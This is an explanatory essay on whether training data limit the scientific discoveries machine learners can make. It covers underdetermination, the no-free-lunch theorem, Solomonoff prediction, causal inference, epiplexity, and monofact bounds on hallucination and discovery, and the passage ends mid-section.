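# Can Training Data Support the World Models That Scientific Discovery Needs?

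## The claim that data limit what a learner can discover

In machine learning, a computer system acquires an ability from examples, called training data, without a programmer writing out the rules. A large language model learns to predict how a text continues, mostly from books, papers, web pages and code that people wrote. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins learns from chemical sequences and measured structures. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions fit the examples. Scientists now use such systems to propose materials, drugs, proofs and hypotheses, but they disagree about how far these proposals can go beyond the science in the training data.

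The data-limit argument holds that a learner's training data limit what it can abstract, and so what it can discover. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends a strong form of it in *LLMs can't jump*. Language models, on this view, can generalise from cases and derive consequences but are "structurally incapable" of the leap to new premises behind a theory such as general relativity. Wolf (2025), the co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, gives a more popular version in *The Einstein AI model*. He writes that language models mostly do "manifold filling", meaning that they fill in the gaps between things people already know.

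Both sides accept that trained systems generalise, meaning that they give correct answers on cases that were not in their training data. A system that could not do this would be a lookup table. The two sides disagree about how far generalisation extends, especially whether it includes producing explanations in terms that nobody has used before.

### A small example and three questions

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to supply the next one. The rule 2ⁿ fits for n = 1, 2 and 3, and gives 16 next. The rule n² − n + 2 also fits, but gives 14. Both rules appear in ordinary mathematics, where 2ⁿ counts the subsets of n objects and n² − n + 2 is the largest number of regions into which n circles can cut a plane. Infinitely many other rules also fit. Adding c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to either formula leaves the first three terms unchanged, because one bracket is always zero, but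 changes the fourth by 6c, so the right choice of c can make the next term any number.

A learner that answers 16 is therefore relying on something besides the data. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. The philosopher Champion notes in *Strong Novelty Regained* that a neural network's inductive bias includes its layout and the starting values of its internal numbers. In a person, it might be years of experience with powers of two.

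The example separates three questions that the debate often runs together.

- Do the data determine the answer? Three terms do not. A fourth term would rule out one of the two formulas, and so would learning that the numbers came from somebody drawing circles.
- Can the learner build the needed concept from what the data contain? If all its rules are quadratic formulas, it will answer 14 and can never write down 2ⁿ, however many terms it sees. If it can define a new operation as the repetition of an old one, it can make powers out of multiplication without ever having met a power.
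- Can this particular learner find the answer? A rule may be expressible and still lie too deep in the search.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, formalize how building a concept and finding an answer interact. They write L^B(f) for the length of the shortest solution to a task f that a learner can discover within a search budget B, and set it to infinity if the budget runs out first. A new basic concept counts as "generative" for a family of tasks if it meets two conditions. The length of its definition plus the total length of the solutions that use it must be less than the total length without it, and L^B(f) must go from infinite to finite for some tasks. As written, the second condition nearly implies the first, because one infinite task makes the old total infinite and any finite total is less than that. The first condition adds a separate requirement only among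 tasks the learner could already solve. On this account, a concept that is fully definable in the old vocabulary can still let the learner find an answer that no search within the budget would have found before.

So when a learner answers 14 and the correct answer is 16, the error alone does not show whether the problem was the data, the concepts available to the learner or its search.

A truth is latent in a corpus, a body of text or data, when no part of the corpus states it but it can be derived from what the corpus contains. For example, the fastest route between two towns may be derivable from two railway timetables even if neither prints it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes statements whose truth the training data already settle from candidates that the data separate from the noise but do not settle, and it counts only the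 latter as discovery. This is too narrow for mathematics, where proving a theorem can be a great discovery even though the theorem follows entirely from known axioms.

A world model is an internal account of how a system works that gives correct answers to new questions about the system, not only the predictions the learner was trained to make. A learner can predict that 14 follows 2, 4, 8 without having one. A learner that has worked out that the numbers count regions formed by circles can also determine that four circles cross in at most 12 points, since each of the six pairs crosses at most twice, and that there are two more regions than crossings. The news site The Decoder, reporting on Zahavy's paper, makes the same contrast with video generators, which may show an apple falling only because that is the most common continuation in their training data.

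A conceptual framework, finally, is the stock of concepts and assumptions in which a field states its questions and answers.

### Three sizes of discovery

The smallest kind of discovery is a new instance of a familiar kind of thing, such as a material that conducts better than its rivals. Chemists could have described such a material before anyone made it. A larger kind is a new law stated in existing terms. When Johannes Kepler announced in 1609 that Mars moves in an ellipse, he connected a curve that geometers had known for some two thousand years with planetary positions that astronomers had long tabulated. The largest kind is a new framework. Einstein described gravity as the curvature of spacetime rather than as a force, which let physicists ask questions that could not be expressed in the older theory.

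The philosopher Emanuele Ratti proposed a similar scale for molecular biology in 2020, according to Champion. On his scale, machine learning might add a model to an existing family, force a revision of the family, or change the background concepts of the field. Ratti thought the last impossible, because biologists must use existing concepts to label the examples or to interpret the output. Champion replies that labelling a phenomenon is very different from explaining it. Seismologists can label places by whether they had an aftershock and still be quite wrong about how aftershocks relate to the main shock, so a model trained on those labels could overturn their ideas. Her point holds for labels, but it does not explain where the replacement idea would come from. She does not need it to, because she is content for people and machines to revise the concepts together.

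Most forms of the data-limit argument apply only to the discovery of new frameworks. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) doubts that agents built on language models can transform a conceptual space, but accepts that they can combine ideas and explore within one, including in scientific work. Not all writers limit the argument this way. Wolf's examples of paradigm shifts include the use of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, to edit genes. This changed biology enormously, but it applied a known mechanism to a known goal and needed no new framework. Wolf's complaint therefore extends beyond frameworks. He wrote in 2025 that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting facts that nobody had related before.

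### Induction, deduction and abduction

Much of the debate uses the vocabulary of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. Induction generalises from cases, as when someone who has met many bilingual Flemish students expects the next one to be bilingual. Abduction infers a hypothesis because it would explain a puzzling fact. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the nineteenth century, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each concluded that an unseen planet, later observed and named Neptune, was pulling on it.

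Deduction cannot supply a theory's premises, because it starts from premises. Zahavy argues that induction cannot supply them when the observations give no sign that the old theory is failing. He concludes that they must then come from abduction, which he thinks language models lack.

"Abduction" has two senses, however, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains. Peirce meant forming hypotheses, while most philosophers today mean choosing the best explanation among hypotheses already proposed, which at worst yields what Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". The data-limit argument needs Peirce's sense. In Peirce's schema, a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that A already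 appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. Saying that a machine cannot abduce therefore only restates the difficulty, unless one also explains where people get A.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the data-limit argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everything a trained system has to go on about the world comes from its training data.
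2. For the largest discoveries those data do not determine the answer, because they fit the old account about as well as the new one.
3. A learner's concepts are abstractions from its data, so it can frame only hypotheses that those concepts, singly or combined, can express; a new framework needs a concept from outside that stock.
4. Where the data leave several hypotheses open, training inclines the learner towards the received one.
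5. Therefore a trained system cannot arrive at a new framework.

This list contains two arguments of unequal strength. A learner cannot discover a concept that it has no way to express. If the learner merely leans towards the received view, discovery is improbable, but a different bias or a very large number of attempts might be enough. Somebody would still have to recognise the good attempt. Cao and Yang call this problem the verifier gap. A new concept may prove useful only on later problems that nobody can yet state, in which case no current score rewards it.

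The usual illustrations fit the weaker argument better, because the concept was already in the data, though most of the texts were against it. Wolf's example is Copernicus, who went against "all his training dataset" in putting the sun at the centre. But Copernicus cited ancient writers who said the earth moves. An article from the Vatican Observatory quotes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained in 1633 on everything published up to then and asked about Galileo's view. A complete library of 1633 would have held both Copernicus's book and Galileo's.

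Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves generate their own data, and laboratory systems can intervene, changing something to see what follows instead of only observing. Both test whether a system has only its training data to learn from. Theorems about learning, philosophical work on rival theories and the history of general relativity bear on what data determine. Literature searches show how much can still be discovered from published work, and observations that went unexplained until somebody supplied a new concept show when existing concepts are not enough. To find out how strongly training keeps a learner to accepted views, researchers can count the truths a language model reaches that were not in its training data, or run a rediscovery test, which checks whether a system can reach a known discovery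 without having been told it. They might train a model only on text from before a chosen date, or give it planetary data and see whether it finds the laws of Kepler and Newton. Such tests are vulnerable to leakage, in which knowledge of the answer, or from after the date, gets into a model that should lack it.

### If people learn from data too

On his blog, Sean Goedecke gives the most common reply, which is that people also form new ideas by recombining old ones, and so are "also bounded by their training data". This seriously weakens the third step, because people did arrive at the concept of curved spacetime. Either a learner can build such a concept from its experience, or people draw on something besides data, which a defender of the argument has to identify.

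Zahavy attributes the limit to language models' lack of bodily experience. Einstein imagined what a falling observer would feel, and a language model has never felt anything. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, object that Max Planck needed no bodily experience when he proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy in discrete amounts. They argue that Planck differed from a language model because he faced consequences for leaving a contradiction unresolved, whereas a model with fixed parameters faces none for being wrong. They oversimplify the history when they say that Planck had no dataset pointing toward his idea, because he had fitted a radiation formula to new laboratory measurements two months before he derived it from energy quanta.

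*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues against the appeal to embodiment. A single counterexample would refute the thesis that every act of scientific abduction requires continuous physical interaction. A weaker thesis holds only that understanding derives from concepts built by people with bodies. Language models already draw on those concepts, because they train on what such people wrote.

*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) takes a middle position with a mathematical model of how a stock of concepts grows. In the model, a learner may add a new dimension to its concepts only when the residual, the part of its experience that the current concepts leave unexplained, has enough structure to justify the added complexity. The same rule applies to imagined cases, which add nothing if the old concepts already explain them. On this view, the data need not contain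 the new concept, but the learner must find a patterned mismatch between its current concepts and either its observations or its own imagined cases.

Cao and Yang raise the same issue in a thought experiment. They ask whether a model with no exposure to mathematics, shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, would form the concept of number and keep it for later use. They doubt that any mid-2026 system would. They also acknowledge DreamCoder, a program that solves small programming tasks, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into named functions and uses those on later tasks. DreamCoder works in a formal language and is given a test of success, so how far its ability extends remains open.

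### Whether discovery requires understanding

Philosophers of science disagree about what a discoverer must be like. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, treats discovery as an achievement that requires competence in the field and the ability to reflect on that competence, and finds that current AI falls short on both. Others also require general knowledge of the domain, including world models. Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, call these views Cognitivist and reject them. They hold that a discoverer is whoever reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge, by whatever means.

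Duede and Friedman conclude that competence, reflection and general knowledge usually accompany scientific discovery but are not necessary to it. Their dispute with cognitivists centres on three cases. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, which few people would call a scientific discovery. In 2004 palaeontologists who had searched the Canadian Arctic for years found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, which everyone would call one. Cognitivists attribute the difference to the palaeontologists' expertise. But in 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, discovered the pulsar when she noticed regular bursts of "scruff" in the output of a radio telescope, although she could not say what they were.

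The pulsar example supports Duede and Friedman less well than they suppose. Bell Burnell knew her instrument's normal output well enough to see that this signal did not belong, and that knowledge is a competence, if a modest one. Duede and Friedman also exclude the farmers, arguing that exposing an artefact by accident is not a success at revealing a gap. But it is hard to distinguish a success from an accident without mentioning some ability of the finder. Some scientists also object that a discoverer needs standing in the research community. They grant that existing AI systems mostly lack this standing, but regard the requirement as a social convention that could change.

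Much of this dispute is about who or what deserves credit for a discovery, which doesn't affect whether a system could produce a correct new theory. The claim that discovery doesn't require a world model does bear on the data-limit argument. Duede and Friedman's machine examples are a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, found by a program built around a language model, and an imagined future version of the protein-structure program AlphaFold. In both, people had already specified the problem in existing terms. A system might well solve such problems without any general understanding and still need a world model to replace those terms.

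## What data can settle on their own: results from philosophy and mathematics

The second step of the data-limit argument is that data do not determine the largest discoveries. Long before machine learning, philosophers argued that data do not determine even a small generalisation, such as the colour of the next emerald.

### Underdetermination

Nelson Goodman published his "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman coined the word "grue" for anything that is examined before a time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. If t is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. The same evidence, generalised in the same way, therefore supports the prediction that an emerald first examined tomorrow will be grue, and therefore blue.

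Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" has to mention a time only if one starts with the words "green" and "blue". If "bleen" swaps the two colours, a native speaker of grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so the mention of a time is not a reason to prefer "green". He concluded that people generalise with "green" because they have often done so successfully. This explains the habit, but a newly coined scientific concept has no such record, and Goodman had to let it inherit one from related terms. Part of a learner's inductive bias therefore lies in its vocabulary.

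In a 1906 book, the French physicist Pierre Duhem had described a different difficulty, which is that an experiment never tests one hypothesis in isolation. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, whereas Newton's theory of light particles predicted that it travels faster. But that prediction also relied on assumptions about how water attracts the particles, so a physicist could have kept the particles and changed the assumptions. W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call the two claims together the Duhem–Quine thesis. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, for instance, astronomers could have given up Newton's law of gravity instead of proposing another planet, Neptune.

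These arguments concern only what is logically consistent with the evidence. Larry Laudan objected in "Demystifying Underdetermination" (1990) that it can be unreasonable to keep a theory even when the evidence logically permits it. For example, an astronomer could explain every failed prediction by positing another unseen planet, but the resulting solar system would soon become implausible. The arguments apply to people as well as machines, since the evidence of 1846 did not single out one theory for Leverrier either. So every learner needs a bias, but how strong or specialised that bias must be is a separate question.

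### No free lunch

David Wolpert turned a related idea into a theorem in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that, under this theorem, every learner is exactly 50% accurate on cases that were not in the training data, when averaged over every possible problem of sorting things into two classes.

For example, if eight objects differ in three yes-or-no features and a learner sees the correct label, yes or no, for five of them, there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the remaining three. Each unseen object is labeled "yes" in four of these ways and "no" in the other four, so any guess about it is right in half of them. Averaged over all eight ways, a learner that continues the pattern in the five labels gets 1.5 of the three right, and so does a learner that always guesses against the pattern.

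The theorem gives every possible labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings have no pattern, because there are too few short programs to produce most long strings. Fewer than one string in a million has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The average world in the theorem is therefore close to one in which coin flips decide everything. The actual world has patterns, and a few pages of equations are enough to work out where the planets will be next year. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, do resemble coin flips. The monofact theorem, which is about facts that occur exactly once in the training data, concerns how models handle these.

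The usual lesson in machine learning is that every algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* is more optimistic, pointing out that a general preference for simple labellings is enough for learning wherever the true labelling is simple. If so, a learner might not need a separate bias for each science.

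### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff worked out an extreme version of this idea in 1964. It is still the strongest mathematical result in favour of learning from data alone.

Solomonoff's predictor assigns a probability to each next bit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, which may be partly random. It starts with every program for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and gives a program of l bits the weight 2^(−l). After each bit, it drops the programs whose output contradicts the sequence so far and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

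Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. At step t, let μₜ be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and let ξₜ be the predicted one. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978:

expected total of (ξₜ − μₜ)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K

The proof has three steps. First, the true process is one of the candidates and has a weight of about 2^(−K), so the predictor assigns every sequence at least about 2^(−K) times its true probability. Second, taking logarithms limits the total relative entropy, a measure of how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones, to K · ln 2. Third, the squared error at any step is at most half the relative entropy at that step. Taking logarithms also adds a constant that depends on the chosen computer, which the short formula leaves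 out.

For K = 1000, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs. Each step where the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total. The predictor therefore makes at most about 34,700 such errors on average, and after the last one its predictions stay within 0.1 of the truth.

This result bears directly on the third step of the data-limit argument, which holds that a learner can frame only hypotheses that its existing concepts can express. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every concept that a program can express, so it never needs a new one, provided that some program can compute the true process.

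That assumption has to hold for the whole sequence. Suppose every second bit copies the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Earlier work showed that the predictor's error on the copied bits still shrinks to zero. But *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) proves that the sum of these errors can be infinite. Raising each error to any power greater than 1 makes the sum finite, but the paper's bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. A simple law can thus be much harder to learn inside unpredictable data than on its own.

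#### Why nobody can build it

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument, which Sterkenburg restates, shows that no computable method can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. On this sequence, the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

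One can approximate Solomonoff's predictor by running more programs for longer. Sterkenburg notes that the approximations eventually approach the right value, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one, so nobody knows when to stop. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge with one another.

Putnam's argument applies to every real learner, including a language model, because every real learner is a computable predictor. The practical harm may be small. The program that generates the sequence a predictor fails on has to run that predictor at every step, so for a language model with billions of parameters, the obvious version of the program is enormous. A learner could fail on that sequence and still learn all the short laws that physicists have written down.

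Goodman's problem also arises here, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A machine with "grue" built in would have a shorter program for grue emeralds than for green ones. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, and given enough data, the predictors for different computers converge in a certain sense. But Sterkenburg points out that the choice of machine can change the complexity of a single sequence by any amount. With only three terms, such as 2, 4, 8, that choice can easily determine which term is predicted next.

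Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the predictor's success. If a predictor gives a process any starting weight w above zero, its total extra loss compared with knowing that process is at most log(1/w). This bound therefore holds as long as every process gets some weight, and favoring short programs is just one way to assign the weights.

#### Prediction without a stated concept

A perfect predictor need not contain a theory that anyone could read. Universal prediction works by averaging over programs. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, stresses that it goes straight from past observations to predicting the next one, without first identifying a true, causal or useful model.

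In the circle example, a program that evaluates n² − n + 2 and a program that draws n circles and counts the regions print the same numbers forever. No further term can favour one over the other, so the predictor uses both. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts this consequence, arguing that predictive power has always been the primary function of science. The result is less satisfactory for someone who wants a world model, because only the program that draws circles contains anything like one.

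### Watching and intervening

Questions about what would happen if somebody changed the system are an important case. Suppose that a lamp and a bell are always either both on or both off, each half the time. Let X = 1 mean that the lamp is on, and Y = 1 that the bell is ringing. Two worlds fit these observations:

| | What sets X and Y | What an observer sees | What happens if someone forces X = 1 |
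|---|---|---|---|
| World A | A fair coin sets both | X = Y = 0 half the time, X = Y = 1 half the time | Y = 1 half the time |
| World B | A fair coin sets X, and X sets Y | The same | Y = 1 always |

These worlds produce exactly the same data, so no number of observations can distinguish them. A single intervention might be enough to do so. If someone forces the lamp on and the bell stays silent, that rules out world B.

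*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this situation is universal. The paper describes a system by a set of rules, each of which computes one variable from other variables and from unobserved influences. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it distinguishes three layers of questions about such a system: seeing (what is observed), doing (what happens under an intervention) and imagining (what would have happened otherwise). For every system there is another that matches it in all observations but differs in the effect of some intervention. Results of interventions almost never settle all questions about what would have happened otherwise, in the sense that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception.

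The gap can reverse a conclusion. In one example, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug looks helpful because doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population happen to have a natural resistance to the disease.

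A lack of correlation can mislead too. In another example, each patient's treatment and recovery depend on two coin flips. Patients take the treatment only when the coins match, and untreated patients recover only if the first coin shows heads. The treatment would save patients who flip tails and then heads, but they never take it because their coins don't match. Treatment and recovery are therefore uncorrelated in the observed data, even though making everyone take the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

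Even a perfect experiment leaves some questions open. If half the patients in a drug trial recover in both the treated and untreated groups, the drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered.

Bareinboim and colleagues caution that their theorem does not mean causes can never be learned from observations. With suitable assumptions, such as partial knowledge of which variables can affect which, observations often determine the effect of an intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise notes that the barrier to causal inference applies when no assumptions are available, and that researchers often justify their assumptions by expert knowledge.

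A language model's training data also contain much more than observational data. Scientific papers report the results of interventions, and textbooks state which things cause which. The theorem therefore does not prevent a language model from answering causal questions about systems that people have already experimented on. It becomes a serious obstacle when a system is new, nobody has intervened on it, and existing knowledge supplies no good assumptions about it.

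### How much noise a formula can survive

More data never help in the coin example, but they do reduce the problem of measurement error. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022), Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues asked when a learner can recover the exact formula behind noisy measurements.

The method scores each candidate formula by the length of a description that contains the formula, its parameters and the remaining errors, with the shortest description scoring best. The true formula scores best when there is little noise, but a trivial rule such as "y is constant" scores best when there is a lot, because a complicated formula no longer reduces the errors enough to offset its own length.

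The changeover happens roughly where saving and cost are equal:

(N/2) · ln(1 + v/s²) = Δ + ((k − 1)/2) · ln N

Here N is the number of measurements, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and v is the variance of the true formula's values. The left side is how much the true formula shortens the description of the errors. On the right, Δ is how much longer the formula itself is than the constant, and k is the number of the formula's parameters. Lengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

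For a formula with v = 1, Δ = 20 and k = 3, the changeover comes at a noise level of about 1.25 with 100 measurements and about 13 with 10,000. This limit rises without bound as measurements accumulate, so enough data will reveal the formula at any finite noise level. *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, the team's popular account, states that beyond the limit "no machine scientist, ever" will find the true model, but this holds only for a fixed set of measurements.

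The equation gives an upper bound, since some other wrong formula may overtake the true one earlier. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested the equation on artificial data, including 40 sets of 100 measurements at each noise level for one formula. Some sets were not enough to identify the formula once the noise reached about 0.6, and virtually none were enough above 2.

When the noise was well above the limit, the method predicted about as well as the noise allowed, even though its formula was wrong. At low noise, it found the right formula and predicted almost perfectly, while a neural network stopped improving because it could only interpolate between the measured points. The comparison illustrates how a model can fit the measured points well without learning the law, but it provides little evidence about modern systems because the network was tiny, with four layers of ten units.

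Prior knowledge enters through Δ. The team based each formula's description length on the operations that occur in a collection of existing equations, so familiar kinds of formula are short. This makes ordinary laws easier to find and unusual ones harder. A learner that invents a concept for expressing an unusual law more briefly would lower Δ and could recover the law from noisier data.

### Whether computing can add anything

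Suppose that a system has finished collecting data and only computes. A well-known theorem, the data processing inequality, seems to rule out any gain. Let W be the part of the world that someone wants to know about, X the data, and Y anything computed from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the data can lose information about the world but cannot create any.

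The theorem is correct, but it measures information for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would gain nothing from a proof, since it could already derive every theorem from the axioms. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners whose computing power is limited. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

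|P| + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The other term is whatever still looks random to that learner. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn from them, and neither does the sequence 010101…, because a tiny program describes it completely.

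Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create structure. These automata are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The team trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result looked random. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the data had high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short to write down, but only rule 54 produced many learnable patterns.

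A learner may acquire a procedure that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name in a detective story, a model must work out who did it, whereas the author just chose someone. In their own experiment, a program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model saw only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence as it went along, a method the program did not contain. This weighs against the idea that a learner can only reproduce what went into making its data, at least where prediction requires it to do more.

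The order of the data also affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first data had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were later much better at judging which side had the advantage, and equally good at chess puzzles.

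The theory behind these experiments is less complete than the experiments suggest. Its main theorems assume that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Even with that assumption, the theorem on structure guarantees only a very small amount of it, which grows with the logarithm of the data's length. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. A model could therefore learn many patterns that don't help with the next scientific problem.

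Their reply still removes one common reason to think that a system with fixed data has nothing left to discover. Finding what is latent in the data may take a great deal of computing, and a learner that finds it can use information it could not use before. But computing cannot distinguish between two worlds that would have produced the same data. Bareinboim and colleagues note that no amount of time, memory or further observation makes up for a missing intervention. Unless something else is already known about how the lamp and the bell are connected, a person or a system that runs its own experiments has to switch the lamp on to find out whether it makes the bell ring.

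## How many unseen truths a language model can reach: a theorem and its test

A system that cannot run its own experiments can still guess, and some of its guesses will be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, which Arda Uzunoglu and colleagues posted in November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to work out how often this happens. They count a model's output as a discovery if it is true and did not appear in the training data. They relate the rate of discoveries to the share of monofacts, the facts that occur exactly once in that data. To prove their theorem, they adapt an earlier one about hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, changing an assumption under which discovery would be almost impossible.

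### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species in the net. By the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 in 100. This is because if the collector removes one butterfly at random, its species is missing from the other 99 exactly when it was the only specimen, which has a 20 in 100 chance.

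In statistics, the missing mass is the chance that the next observation is something new. The collector can estimate it without knowing how many species exist or how common each one is, and after N observations the error is roughly proportional to 1/√N. The estimate assumes that the next butterfly comes from the same place as the others.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the estimate to explain why language models invent facts. The explanation applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to one another, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. If half the lunches in a collection of posts appear exactly once, about half the lunches in future posts will be new to a model trained on that collection.

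A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model that predicts text well is calibrated in a similar sense, so it gives new lunches about as much probability as they have in real posts. About half the lunches it generates will therefore be new, and nearly all of those will be false, because the model cannot distinguish the lunches that really happened from the many others that were possible.

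The theorem makes this precise under idealised conditions. The training data contain only true statements, false candidates vastly outnumber true ones, and, given the training data, no unseen candidate is likelier to be true or more common than any other. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H ≥ μ − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

Here H is the share of the model's outputs that are false, μ is the monofact rate, c is the calibration error, N is the number of training examples, and m describes how rare truths are, with at most e^(−m) truths for each falsehood. With 10,000 examples, a monofact rate of 0.2, a calibration error of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.054. If truths are rare enough for the third term to be negligible, at least 0.126 of the outputs are false, or about one in eight.

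In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) checked the relationship in very simple models, which choose each item in a statement based only on the item before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

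Kalai and Vempala stress that their bound does not apply to facts that follow a rule. A model may never have seen the statement 572 < 120,523, but it can learn how to compare numbers, so there is no statistical reason for it to get the statement wrong. Much of science concerns such facts, which limits what we can learn about discovery from the theorem.

### The step that rules out discovery

Let g(y) be the probability that the model produces a statement y. On average, the share of its outputs that are both new and true is

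D = sum over all unseen y of g(y) · Pr(y is true, given the training data)

Kalai and Vempala assume that the second factor is the same for every unseen statement. Every falsehood is unseen, and there are at most e^(−m) truths per falsehood, so neither this factor nor D can exceed e^(−m). If falsehoods outnumber truths a billion to one, at most one output in a billion is a discovery, on average. A larger model would do no better, because the data contain no clue about which unseen statements are true.

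Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use this assumption to prove that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate. They define "innovation" as any probability that a model gives to unseen statements. If the model spreads this probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, because truths are rare. If it puts all of it on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false too, because the model had no basis for choosing it. The proof doesn't require calibration, so it also applies to badly calibrated models. Within this framework, only a model that never goes beyond its training data is guaranteed not to hallucinate.

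Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan reached a much more hopeful result in 2024 by assuming instead that all the correct strings belong to one language from a known list. A learner that sees only correct examples, and is never told about its errors, can eventually produce new strings that are all correct, even if it can never identify the language. The two results are compatible because the correct strings share a language, which gives the learner the kind of clue that Kalai and Vempala's assumption excludes.

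### A frontier of plausible candidates

Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that the training data gives some clues about which unseen statements are true, but not enough to settle the question. They divide the unseen statements into a frontier and an arbitrary remainder. Each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data, while truths in the remainder are as rare as before. For example, training data that includes the formula of aluminium oxide, Al₂O₃, and the fact that gallium behaves much like aluminium gives good reason to propose Ga₂O₃, but not Ga₁₇O₂.

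This change makes discovery possible, but discoveries still come with hallucinations. Among a model's outputs on the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the model produces between one and nine falsehoods for each new truth. Outputs in the remainder are almost all false. To avoid falsehoods altogether, a model would have to choose only candidates that the data had already settled.

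The ceiling on discovery follows from how often a model says anything new. A well-calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as the source of the data does, which the monofact rate estimates. At most a fraction β of that can be true, so

D ≤ β · (μ + c + sampling error)

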